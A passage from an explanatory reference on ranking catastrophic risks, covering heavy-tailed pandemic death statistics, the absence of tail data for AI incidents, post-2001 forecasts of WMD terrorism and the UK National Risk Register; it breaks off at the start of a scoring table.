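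The authors then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians use for events above a high threshold. The best threshold was around 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics. (COVID-19 was not one of them, because it had killed only about 133,500 people when they compiled the data in April 2020.) They estimated the distribution's shape parameter, ξ, at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. When the tail is heavy, ξ equals 1/α, so α is about 0.62. At that value, an epidemic at least ten times as large is only about four times rarer.

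Finally, they converted the fitted curve back into real deaths and calculated its mean. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The curve's mean is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any on record. When smaller epidemics are included, the mean is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the historical record.

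Ancient death tolls are often little more than anecdotes, so Cirillo and Taleb checked how much errors in them would matter. They made 10,000 copies of the data, varying every toll at random by up to 20 per cent, and ξ stayed above 1 in all of them. It also stayed high when they removed between one and seven epidemics at random. These checks address bad records but not the small number of large epidemics, for which the standard error is a better guide. Two standard errors either side of the ξ estimate of 1.62 give values of α from about 0.38 to 1.72, so the data do not rule out a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede this in a footnote, though they prefer to treat the mean of the converted values as infinite.

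### Where the expected deaths are

Cirillo and Taleb argue that nobody should compare deaths from infectious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. They want planners to prepare for extremes rather than averages, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest seas. Ranking risks by expected harm requires such comparisons. Their objection is fair against an average of past tolls, which leaves out epidemics larger than any so far. It is weaker against an expected toll that includes the tail, because extremes make up most of that toll when the tail exponent α is small enough.

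How much they make up can be worked out from a simple power law that runs from 200,000 deaths to 8 billion and then stops. The calculation is this reference's own arithmetic, not Cirillo and Taleb's. In a power law, the probability of an epidemic of size x is proportional to 1/x^(α+1). Each such epidemic kills x people, so its contribution to expected deaths is proportional to 1/x^α. Adding up the contributions from 100 million deaths to the limit, and dividing by the total over the whole range, gives the share of expected deaths in the largest epidemics:

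share = (h^(1−α) − y^(1−α)) / (h^(1−α) − ℓ^(1−α))

The calculations are easier with 200,000 deaths as the unit. The lower end ℓ is then 1, the 100 million mark y is 500, and the upper limit h is 40,000.

- α = 0.62: (40,000^0.38 − 500^0.38) / (40,000^0.38 − 1) = (56.1 − 10.6) / (56.1 − 1) = 0.83
- α = 1.5: (500^−0.5 − 40,000^−0.5) / (1 − 40,000^−0.5) = (0.0447 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 0.04

Reversing both subtractions in the second line keeps the differences positive and does not change the result. When α is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and the share is ln(80)/ln(40,000), or 41 per cent.

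| α | Chance that an epidemic above 200,000 deaths passes 100 million | Mean deaths per epidemic | Share of expected deaths above 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1 in 50 | 18 million | 83% |
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 2.1 million | 41% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 11,000 | 600,000 | 4% |

At 0.62, an analyst who wants to reduce expected deaths has to work mainly on epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the same ones that worry an analyst who ranks by worst case. At 1.5, smaller epidemics account for 96 per cent of the expected deaths, which an analyst who studied only the largest would miss.

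The exponent α can also change the order of two risks. Suppose that two diseases have the same α, but one can reach all 8 billion people, while the other is confined to a region of 80 million and causes large epidemics twice as often. If α is 0.62, the global disease kills an average of 18 million people per epidemic and the regional one 2.9 million. Doubling the regional figure to account for frequency still leaves it below 6 million, so the global disease ranks first by both expected harm and worst-case severity. If α is 1.5, the averages are about 600,000 and 570,000. The global disease's higher limit now adds little to its average, so the regional disease ranks first by expected harm because its epidemics are twice as frequent. The global disease still ranks first by worst-case severity.

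Ranking by expected harm and ranking by worst-case severity give the same order only when the tail is heavy enough. Frequency still matters, because if the regional epidemics were seven times as common, they would rank first by expected harm even with the heavy tail. The historical estimate of α is too imprecise to show by itself whether the two rankings agree. Within two standard errors of that estimate, the share of expected deaths that comes from pandemics killing more than 100 million people ranges from 94 per cent down to 1 per cent.

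### Other curves through the same data

Álvaro Corral, a researcher in Barcelona, reanalysed the 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). He found that a power law may fit them, but that distributions without a power-law tail could explain them equally well. One is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Its theoretical mean is finite, so it avoids the puzzle of the infinite average. Corral also found that the estimate of α rose from 0.34 to above 1 as he raised the threshold at which the tail begins. In a true power law, it would stay about the same.

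This undermines the claim that pandemic deaths follow a power law, but it weakens the conclusion about ranking less. In Corral's log-normal fit, the natural logarithm of deaths has a mean of 10.43 and a standard deviation of 3.60. Among epidemics that kill between 200,000 and 8 billion people, this fit still places about 81 per cent of expected deaths in those that kill more than 100 million (again by this reference's own arithmetic). A log-normal eventually falls faster than a power law, but this one is so wide that the difference hardly shows even at death tolls close to the world's population.

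Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, accepts the exponent of 0.62 for the sake of argument and varies only how the curve ends. Depending on the ending, the mean toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranges from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion formula gives one of the higher figures, 26.5 million in Corral's simplified version, because it moves all the probability that an unlimited power law would give to tolls above the world population to just below that limit. Roughly one large epidemic in 700 would then kill almost everyone alive, and Corral sees no physical reason to expect that.

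We cannot tell from the historical record which ending is right. The sharper endings differ only above about a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that 72 epidemics would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one that large. He also considers a curve that bends down gradually, as it might if outbreaks die out before they reach everybody. When the bend is at about 800 million deaths, the mean falls to 6.6 million. By similar arithmetic to before, epidemics that kill more than 100 million people then account for 53 per cent of expected deaths instead of 83. Under that curve, 25 large epidemics would still have had about a one in five chance of including one as deadly as the Black Death, so the record gives little reason to reject it.

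Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that people should assess the risk by other measures. Anyone who has to rank pandemics against other risks by expected harm will find that advice hard to follow, but it is a good reason to distrust a ranking that would change if the mean were several times higher or lower. The qualitative finding is more robust, since very large epidemics account for half or more of the expected deaths under most of these curves.

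### Estimates per year

Estimating harm per year also requires knowing how often large epidemics occur. The record contains 25 since 429 BC, an average of one every 98 years, but 11 of them began after 1850, an average of one every 15 years. With Cirillo and Taleb's mean of 20.1 million deaths per epidemic, the average rate since 429 BC gives about 200,000 expected deaths a year, and the rate since 1850 gives about 1.3 million. Better record-keeping explains some of the increase, and larger populations and faster travel probably explain some of the rest.

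*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, takes an approach closer to Rasmussen's. This chapter of the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities* (2025) simulates the next year 100,000 times, modelling how outbreaks start and spread and what slows them. In these simulations, pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola kill an average of 26,000.

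One research team estimates that the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is 2 to 3 per cent a year, or roughly even odds over 25 years. For COVID-19's toll, they use the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022. Their own tables suggest a higher probability, with a 4.2 per cent yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million. In those tables, a chance of 2 to 3 per cent corresponds to a toll of about 22 to 35 million. By either estimate, the common description of COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event makes such pandemics sound too rare.

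The simulated tail is heavy, though less heavy than the one fitted to historical data. Epidemics above 100 million deaths make up 0.6 per cent of the simulated events and cause 45 per cent of the expected deaths, about what a power law with α just under 1 would give. But no single exponent describes the whole curve, which steepens as the death toll rises. The yearly probability of exceeding a given toll falls only from 6.3 per cent at 1 million deaths to 4.2 per cent at 10 million. It then falls sevenfold between 10 million and 100 million, and fivefold between 110 million and 220 million. Extrapolating from an α measured at the lower end would therefore greatly overstate the chance of the largest pandemics.

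Madhav and colleagues compare respiratory pandemics with ordinary lower respiratory infections, which kill about 2.4 million people a year, nearly the same as the expected annual toll from the pandemics. The two rank about equally by expected harm, but pandemics rank far higher by worst case, because a one-in-a-thousand-year pandemic would kill 220 million people, while the toll from ordinary infections changes little from year to year. They think planners should give severe epidemics at least as much effort as ordinary infections, arguing for some catastrophe aversion because a sudden spike in deaths may disrupt the economy more than a steady toll.

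They suggest that each country choose a yearly probability and prepare for an epidemic of that rarity, much as engineers design urban drains for a one-in-50-year storm and critical levees for a one-in-1,000-year flood. Their example is an epidemic with a 5 per cent yearly chance, which kills 5.6 million people worldwide in the simulations. This would be a modest target, because epidemics rarer than one in 35 years account for 87 per cent of the expected deaths. A country that prepared only for more frequent epidemics would not reduce most of the expected harm, except where the same laboratories and vaccines also helped in a larger one.

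The published margins of error for these estimates reflect only random variation between simulated years, not uncertainty about the model. The authors say that governments might respond to an extreme pandemic with drastic measures that reduce the death toll, or that society might collapse and make it far higher. They regard the 2.5 million as a lower bound, partly because they leave out several kinds of disease.

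### No comparable record for AI

The historical epidemics were natural, and Madhav and colleagues exclude deliberate releases and laboratory accidents. A person who sets out to cause an epidemic, with or without help from AI, can choose the pathogen and the place of release, so the frequency and sizes of past outbreaks may not apply. The exponent is even less useful in other risk domains, each of which would need its own data. Infectious diseases can kill enormous numbers of people because each case causes further cases. Some harms from AI might spread similarly, while others, such as bad advice to one user, might stay small unless the same fault affects many users at once.

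Nobody appears to have published a tail exponent for the harm from AI incidents. The nearest study, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), analysed 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker rates each incident's severity for ten types of harm, and separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The study measured how unevenly the ratings are distributed with versions of the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy were the most concentrated.

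That could be a sign of heavy tails, but it is weak evidence. As Giudici and colleagues stress, the ratings only put incidents in order. A rating of 4 does not mean twice the harm of a 2, so nobody can calculate α from the ratings. Such an index will also be high for any harm that appears in only a few incidents, even if none of them is a disaster. *AI Harmonics* (2025), an earlier method for ranking AI harms, also uses ordered categories of severity.

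*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger collection by searching hundreds of millions of news records and grouping reports about the same incident. The number of reports per incident, which measures how much attention journalists gave it, follows a power law. A fake video of a celebrity may get far more coverage than a fault that makes thousands of people lose their benefits.

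AI incident databases also miss many incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systematically under-reported, so that even a database that counts some incidents wrongly probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. If journalists overlook small incidents more often than large ones, the large ones will make up too great a share of the data, and the estimated tail will be too heavy. Records of ancient epidemics have the same problem, because chroniclers were more likely to record a plague that emptied cities than one that killed 2,000 people.

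Insurers have the strongest commercial reason to want a loss distribution for AI, but they don't have one either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses assumed losses for accidents caused by AI agents because no systematic history of claims exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use while the largest losses seem to be growing, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to a rising number of wrongful-death lawsuits. It forecasts from a handful of cases that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control extreme risks.

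Some researchers assume a heavy tail because the mechanism they are modelling seems likely to produce one. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models damage that jumps when some property of a system passes a critical level, and works out when the chance of a jump matches the tail of the damage distribution. The result depends on how that property fluctuates, for which there are few data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers the more ordinary possibility that one fault or exploit hits many customers of the same AI service at once. According to the paper, such a model can be calibrated only by analogy with cloud outages, compromised software suppliers and faulty model updates, because there is no history of AI catastrophes to fit. An analyst who does this takes the shape of the tail from another field, and that shape determines how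 much the worst case counts.

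## Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction after 2001

American officials who ranked terrorist threats after 2001 had almost no past cases to go on, because no terrorist had ever exploded a nuclear weapon and very few had killed anyone with a biological one. They still put nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks near the top of their list, above the bombings and shootings that terrorists carry out far more often. Critics later accused them of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. The dispute is about how likely such attacks were, which nobody could measure, from enemies who could study the defences and plan around them.

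### Five deaths and a one per cent chance

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* cites former senator Bob Graham as saying that the panic and the investigation also cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him.

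That November, Vice President Dick Cheney learned that a retired Pakistani nuclear official had met Osama bin Laden. His advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered to help al-Qaeda get a bomb. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney answered that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

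An official who ranks by expected harm gives a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people the same weight as 1,000 deaths. Under Cheney's rule, a 1 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance of that attack both count as 100,000 deaths. The rule therefore sets a cut-off but gives an intelligence service no way to rank the many threats above it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, discussing the rule in the London Review of Books in 2008, gave an example from Suskind's book. Officials wrongly suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital pictures, and in 2003 they sent large numbers of soldiers into Grand Central Station several times.

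In response to these fears, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to more than $5 billion in 2005. In 2004 Congress also created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack.

### Two forecasts

Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the American programme for dismantling Soviet weapons, asked specialists how likely such an attack was. He sent questions to 132 people whose opinions he respected and published the 85 replies in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The first two columns of figures below show their average estimates. The last column shows the chance of a decade without such an attack, calculated from each ten-year estimate.

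| Attack | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | No attack in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 29.2% | 71% |
| Major biological attack | 19.7% | 32.6% | 67% |
| Major chemical attack | 20.1% | 30.5% | 70% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" | 27.1% | 39.8% | 60% |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. The median for a nuclear attack within ten years was only 20 per cent, but four people answered 100 per cent and pulled the average up. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the answers and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 per cent of the variation. Many respondents also seem to have written 50 per cent when they didn't know. About a fifth of the ten-year answers on dirty bombs were between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with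 6 per cent in the range just below and 1 per cent just above.

The survey is therefore a poor basis for ranking the weapons. Dirty bombs came out as more likely than nuclear explosions in the more thorough of Booker and colleagues' tests, but the small gap between nuclear and biological attacks could easily be due to chance. Lugar also did not ask how many people each attack would kill, and a dirty bomb, the most likely attack on his list, would probably kill far fewer than a nuclear explosion.

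Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk of some such attack "as high as 50%" over five years and 70 per cent over ten. The 50 per cent figure became the most widely repeated, although no expert had given it. Booker and colleagues could not find any combination of the averages or medians that produces either number. A catalogue of the survey's citations, compiled by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), includes a thesis on measuring radioactivity in lungs that presents the 50 per cent as the finding of leading experts. Of the 119 documents that cite the survey, 105 use its results with little or no criticism, although Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll.

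In December 2008 the WMD Commission, which Congress had set up under Graham and another former senator, Jim Talent, made a bolder forecast. Its report, *World at Risk*, said that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission expected a biological weapon rather than a nuclear one. The WMD Commission (2010) later called this assessment unanimous, but one commissioner, Henry Sokolski, had criticised it within weeks. He told the Arms Control Association that the forecast depended on a government estimate under which a letter that killed one person could count as an attack. Representative Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time to "retire the fear card". ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several speakers at a counterterrorism conference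 also doubted that the risk was so high.

Neither forecast came true. According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in Lugar's questions happened between 2005 and 2024, which includes all the years the commission's forecast covered.

### Probabilities for an enemy who adapts

The government also tried to calculate the risk. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the new Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years and use the results to guide spending. The first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents, 27 of them natural and one a drug-resistant anthrax. The contractor used event trees, as Rasmussen's team had for reactors. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, such as terrorists choosing a certain target, choosing a certain agent, or obtaining it. Epidemic models then supplied the number of victims.

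A committee of the National Academies reviewed the work at the department's request and rejected it as a basis for decisions. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models that were much more detailed than the data could support. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five of the committee's members, explains their main objection, which is that a terrorist, unlike a failing pump, chooses a target and a weapon, and will choose differently if the defences change.

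A made-up case shows why this matters for ranking. Agent X would kill 10,000 people and agent Y 8,000. Experts think there is a 90 per cent chance that an attacker would pick X. The government can afford either a vaccine that would cut deaths from X to 1,000, or better disease surveillance that would cut deaths from each agent by 30 per cent.

| Defence | Expected deaths per attack if the 90 per cent stays fixed | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
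|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Vaccine against X | 1,700 | 8,000 |
| Surveillance | 6,860 | 7,000 |

If the probabilities are fixed, the vaccine appears to save nearly three times as many lives as surveillance (8,100 versus 2,940). But an attacker who knows about the vaccine switches to Y, and surveillance then saves more lives.

Parnell and colleagues also make a less convincing argument. They say that if experts had assessed the attacks of 11 September in advance, the small probabilities of that target and that weapon would have multiplied to almost nothing, and the risk would have looked insignificant. This is true of any single path through an event tree, but an analyst adds up all the paths, and dividing them more finely does not reduce the total. The mistake is to rank one narrowly described attack against a broad category such as floods.

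The committee proposed several alternatives, including game theory, in which analysts work out which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims instead of guessing its probability. This is close to worst-case ranking, which makes sense for choosing between defences because a capable enemy will look for the weakest point. But analysts must still judge what the terrorists want and can do, and the method does not give the probability that anyone will attack at all, which is needed to compare the expected harm of bioterrorism with that of influenza.

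The department said that it valued the review and would adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated (Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*). The reviewers thought a deliberately started pandemic could cause millions of casualties, and they wanted a better calculation of the risk.

An intelligence official, the head of the National Counterproliferation Center, made a different complaint to Congress in 2006. He said the main questions were what real adversaries intended and were able to do, and warned that people who looked only at the technology could end up with "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes his testimony.

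### The charge of threat inflation

In a 2005 monograph for the US Army War College, Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued that officials had spent billions on the threat of biological weapons without properly analysing who could carry out an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working biological weapon. Al-Qaeda's efforts in Afghanistan had also made little progress. Leitenberg thought that the warnings were dangerous too. He cited a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

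John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, applied a cost-benefit test to American homeland security as a whole. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) puts the extra cost over the decade after 2001 at more than $1 trillion, including $690 billion of direct spending and indirect costs such as the time passengers lose at airports. For their test they used a narrower figure of $75 billion a year, which *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* breaks down into $50 billion for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local government.

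Instead of guessing how many attacks there would be, they asked how many there would have to be for the money to be well spent:

break-even attacks per year = extra cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the loss that the extra spending prevents)

They took $100 million as the loss from an attack about as bad as the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010 might have been. Their results imply that the extra spending prevents 45 per cent of losses. For the $75 billion of extra spending to be worth it, there would have to be 1,667 such attacks a year ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)), or more than four a day. If each attack did $1 billion of damage, there would have to be 167 a year. They wrote for Nieman Watchdog that an attack on the scale of 11 September, which they put at $200 billion, would have to happen roughly once a year.

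This is close to decisive for ordinary terrorism, because no plausible error in the inputs would turn a handful of plots into 1,667. The same is not true for weapons of mass destruction, because a nuclear explosion that killed 500,000 people would count as a $5 trillion loss at $10 million a life. By the same formula, the spending would break even if one such attack would happen every 30 years without it. The average answer in Lugar's survey, 29.2 per cent over ten years, is equivalent to about one attack every 29 years. This comparison favours the spending, since Lugar asked about attacks anywhere in the world and most of the money went on defences against much smaller ones. But the spending could pass the test for people who believed Lugar's experts, so the argument still depends on the probability of the worst case.

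Mueller and Stewart also describe how officials avoided that question. To decide which sites to protect, the department often gave each site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A site with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and rank above a site that scored 50 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying the two scores, as expected harm requires, would rank the first site last.

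In a Wall Street Journal column that Booker and colleagues reproduce, Carl Bialik suggested that specialists in terrorist weapons naturally tend to overstate the risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. He added that politicians who commission such estimates usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results do that best.

### What a quiet decade shows

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that a rare event may be a real danger and still not happen for ten years. The table above supports this for any single weapon. The experts' average implied a 71 per cent chance of a decade without a nuclear attack, so the absence of one was the expected result, and it proved only the four people who had answered 100 per cent wrong.

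Booker and colleagues are harsher. They calculate that the experts' five-year rate implied a 61 per cent chance of no nuclear attack in fifteen years, and they consider such forecasts little better than tossing a coin. But no attack occurred, which is the outcome the experts thought more likely. In a separate illustration, Booker and colleagues show that the absence of an attack should only slightly lower the ten-year estimate of anyone who started from the survey, from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent for a nuclear attack.

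The combined forecasts fare worse. Lugar's figure was a 70 per cent chance of some attack in ten years. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 5 per cent. A decade without an attack had a 30 per cent chance if Lugar's figure is right and a 95 per cent chance if the sceptic's is, so it favours the sceptic by about three to one. Two such decades favour the sceptic by ten to one. The commission gave a chance of just over 50 per cent for five years, and five years without an attack favour the sceptic by about two to one. This is real evidence that the forecasts exaggerated the risk from weapons of mass destruction in general, but almost no evidence that they exaggerated the risk from nuclear weapons in particular.

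The forecasters' other defence is that the precautions worked. The commission had made its warning conditional on the world failing to act, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Deterrence is hard to rule out, and some of the work clearly reduced the danger. By 2005 the programme that Lugar had founded with Senator Sam Nunn had helped to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads. But both forecasts covered the whole world, and most countries spent far less than the United States on guarding their cities. If American defences had stopped the attackers, some of them would probably have struck elsewhere.

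A stronger argument for biodefence is that epidemics also start naturally. The smallpox vaccine that the government helped to develop for its emergency stockpile became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022. In the simulations described earlier, pandemics kill an expected 2.5 million people a year worldwide. At $10 million a life, $5 billion of biodefence pays for itself if it saves 500 of those lives a year, or one in 5,000. Vaccines for diseases that rarely occur naturally, such as anthrax, would save few of those lives, so the argument supports laboratories and surveillance better than much of the stockpile.

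### Twenty-nine per cent or one in a million

Two scholars who modelled nuclear terrorism in similar ways reached opposite conclusions. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published his model in 2006. He estimated how many groups might try to get a bomb, how often they would try, and their chances of acquiring the material, building a weapon and delivering it. His illustrative figures gave a 29 per cent probability of an attack within ten years, almost exactly the average in Lugar's survey.

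Mueller listed twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from finding a corrupt insider to detonating the finished bomb. If the chance of overcoming each one is 50 per cent, which he considered generous to the terrorists, the chance of overcoming all twenty is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If the chance for each is one in three, the chance of overcoming all twenty is one in 3.5 billion.

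Both multiplied the probabilities of successive steps. Much of the difference comes from the number of steps, because people who divide a task into more steps seldom raise their estimate for each one enough to compensate. Four steps at 50 per cent each give a 6 per cent chance overall, and twenty give about one in a million. Raising each of the twenty steps to 90 per cent gives 12 per cent.

Multiplying 50 per cent by itself twenty times also assumes that all groups are equally able and that the obstacles are independent, which was the mistake made with the two reactor pumps. Suppose instead that one group in twenty is highly competent, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, while the others have about 48 per cent. The average at each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance that a group picked at random gets through all twenty is now about 0.6 per cent, some 6,000 times higher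 than before. Nearly all of that chance comes from the competent group.

Bunn's estimate is no more reliable. It depends on guesses about how many groups are secretly trying and how often, and halving the assumed number of attempts nearly halves the result. Its agreement with Lugar's survey does not confirm it, because the two may not be independent. Booker and colleagues list Bunn's article among those that cite the survey, and specialists in 2005 and 2006 were reading the same intelligence and each other's work.

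### When precaution makes sense

Cheney's rule is an extreme form of the precautionary principle, and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses it as one in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). His main objection to such principles is that precautions can create or increase other dangers, which he calls "substitute risks". A rule that forbids any action that could lead to catastrophe may also forbid doing nothing, and then it gives no guidance.

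The response to terrorism after 2001 may have caused other harms. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate of 2,300 additional road deaths in the United States by the end of 2003, among people who drove because they feared flying or disliked the extra screening. They also suggest that the Department of Homeland Security's preoccupation with terrorism made the damage from Hurricane Katrina worse. Biodefence gave more people access to dangerous microbes. The Arms Control Association reported that tens or even hundreds of high-containment laboratories did not have to register with the government. According to the FBI, the one fatal anthrax attack came from inside a high-containment laboratory.

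The largest substitute risk was the invasion of Iraq, which Furedi also used as an example. Waldron thinks that some officials lied about Iraq's weapons, but that others sincerely believed there was a chance, perhaps one in five, that the weapons existed. That was more than enough to justify action under the one per cent doctrine. By his account, the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. If it killed 100,000 people and had a 1 per cent chance of preventing an attack, the attack would have had to kill 10 million people for the expected deaths to balance. At one in five, the attack would have had to kill 500,000, even assuming that Iraq would certainly have used any weapons it had.

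Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution, which he calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. In its mildest version, regulators only have to take the expected harm of an unlikely catastrophe seriously. In stronger versions, they also spend more to prevent it than the expected harm alone would justify, as people do when they buy insurance. One reason is that a disaster has knock-on effects beyond the immediate deaths, as the anthrax letters did. This premium works like an exponent slightly above 1 in the formula for catastrophe aversion. Sunstein considers it reasonable to remove the worst case first only where regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, and even then they must weigh the costs and new risks of doing so.

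In a 2006 article on a "core" precautionary principle, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner specifies when to use maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. He takes three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes invented disasters.

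Securing weapons material in the former Soviet Union comes close to meeting these conditions. The experts' answers on nuclear attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, the loss of a city is unacceptable, and the cost was small. Lugar records that America's main partners had pledged $10 billion over ten years, compared with the $75 billion a year in Mueller and Stewart's test. Invading Iraq does not meet the conditions, because the invasion was supposed to be the safe option but had an unacceptable outcome of its own. Sunstein has objected that conditions this narrow make the rule nearly trivial, since anyone would protect themselves against disaster if they had to give up almost nothing they cared about. The objection is fair, but officials in 2002 would still have benefited from checking the rule.

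Waldron agrees with much of Sunstein's case against Cheney but objects that Sunstein neglects justice. Cost-benefit analysts value lives by what people would pay to avoid a risk, and poor people would pay less because they have less. This method values the life of someone who cannot raise $100,000 to escape a 10 per cent chance of death at less than $1 million. Waldron also objects, mainly in relation to climate change, that Sunstein says little about who bears the costs and who gets the protection. This objection applies at least as well to Iraq, where the people who died in the war were mostly not the people it was meant to protect. Neither expected harm nor worst-case severity measures how costs and protection are distributed.

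### The precedent for AI

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on this history before making his own estimate of deaths from AI-assisted attacks. He cites the 2008 review as part of a long debate over whether to calculate terrorism risks at all, and he uses Bunn and Mueller to warn that experts with similar models can disagree enormously. He concludes from this literature that analysts should keep their models simple, consult experts with a range of views and discuss the threat in words as well as numbers. He also repeats the claim that Lugar's experts "estimated a 50% likelihood" of an attack within five years, although none of them gave that figure.

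The comparison is close in one respect, because AI companies also face people who adapt. If one company blocks dangerous biological questions, a determined person can try another company's model, much as the attacker in the example above switched from X to Y. An evaluator who assumes that attackers' choices stay fixed will overestimate how much a safeguard reduces harm, for the reason the National Academies committee gave. The 2006 warning about looking only at technology also applies to capability evaluations.

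But evaluators today can give some novices an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group complete a laboratory task. This provides data on one step in the chain that Lugar's experts had to guess, though the number of people who would attempt an attack remains as uncertain as before.

The rarity of attacks since 2001 is also weaker evidence about AI than about the threats of that time. If attacks were rare because few people had the skill, and AI supplies the skill, the old rate no longer applies. But people have made this argument before. One of Lugar's respondents wrote in 2005 that "biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons", and the National Academies committee wrote in 2008 that the technology was already within reach of small groups and even disturbed individuals. These warnings may still prove correct. Leitenberg thought attacks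 had stayed rare because access to the science had never been the only obstacle. If he was right, an AI model that removed that obstacle would raise the risk by less than its test scores suggest.

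## The United Kingdom's risk register and its reasonable worst cases

The British government's public National Risk Register puts terrorism on the same chart as pandemics, floods, power cuts and dam failures, whereas American officials after 2001 mostly compared terrorist attacks with one another. For each danger, British officials write a reasonable worst case, a severe scenario that leaves out the most unlikely variants, and score its likelihood and impact. The method therefore draws on both expected harm and worst-case severity. It failed in its largest test, COVID-19, although the government had planned for a pandemic that would kill far more people.

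### How the register scores a risk

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, a short introduction the government published with it.

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which writes the scenario with the help of experts. In 2019 instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, officials asked owners for a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk that draws on intelligence, data or past events. Using the same standard for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another. In 2019 officials also left out any scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening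 over the next one to two years. A similar cut-off in the earlier example of three invented domains removed the domain that could kill a billion people.

Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years, or within two years if it is an attack, because malicious threats change faster. To estimate the likelihood of an attack, officials combine estimates of the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 guide. The bands for deaths and costs are examples from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

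| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
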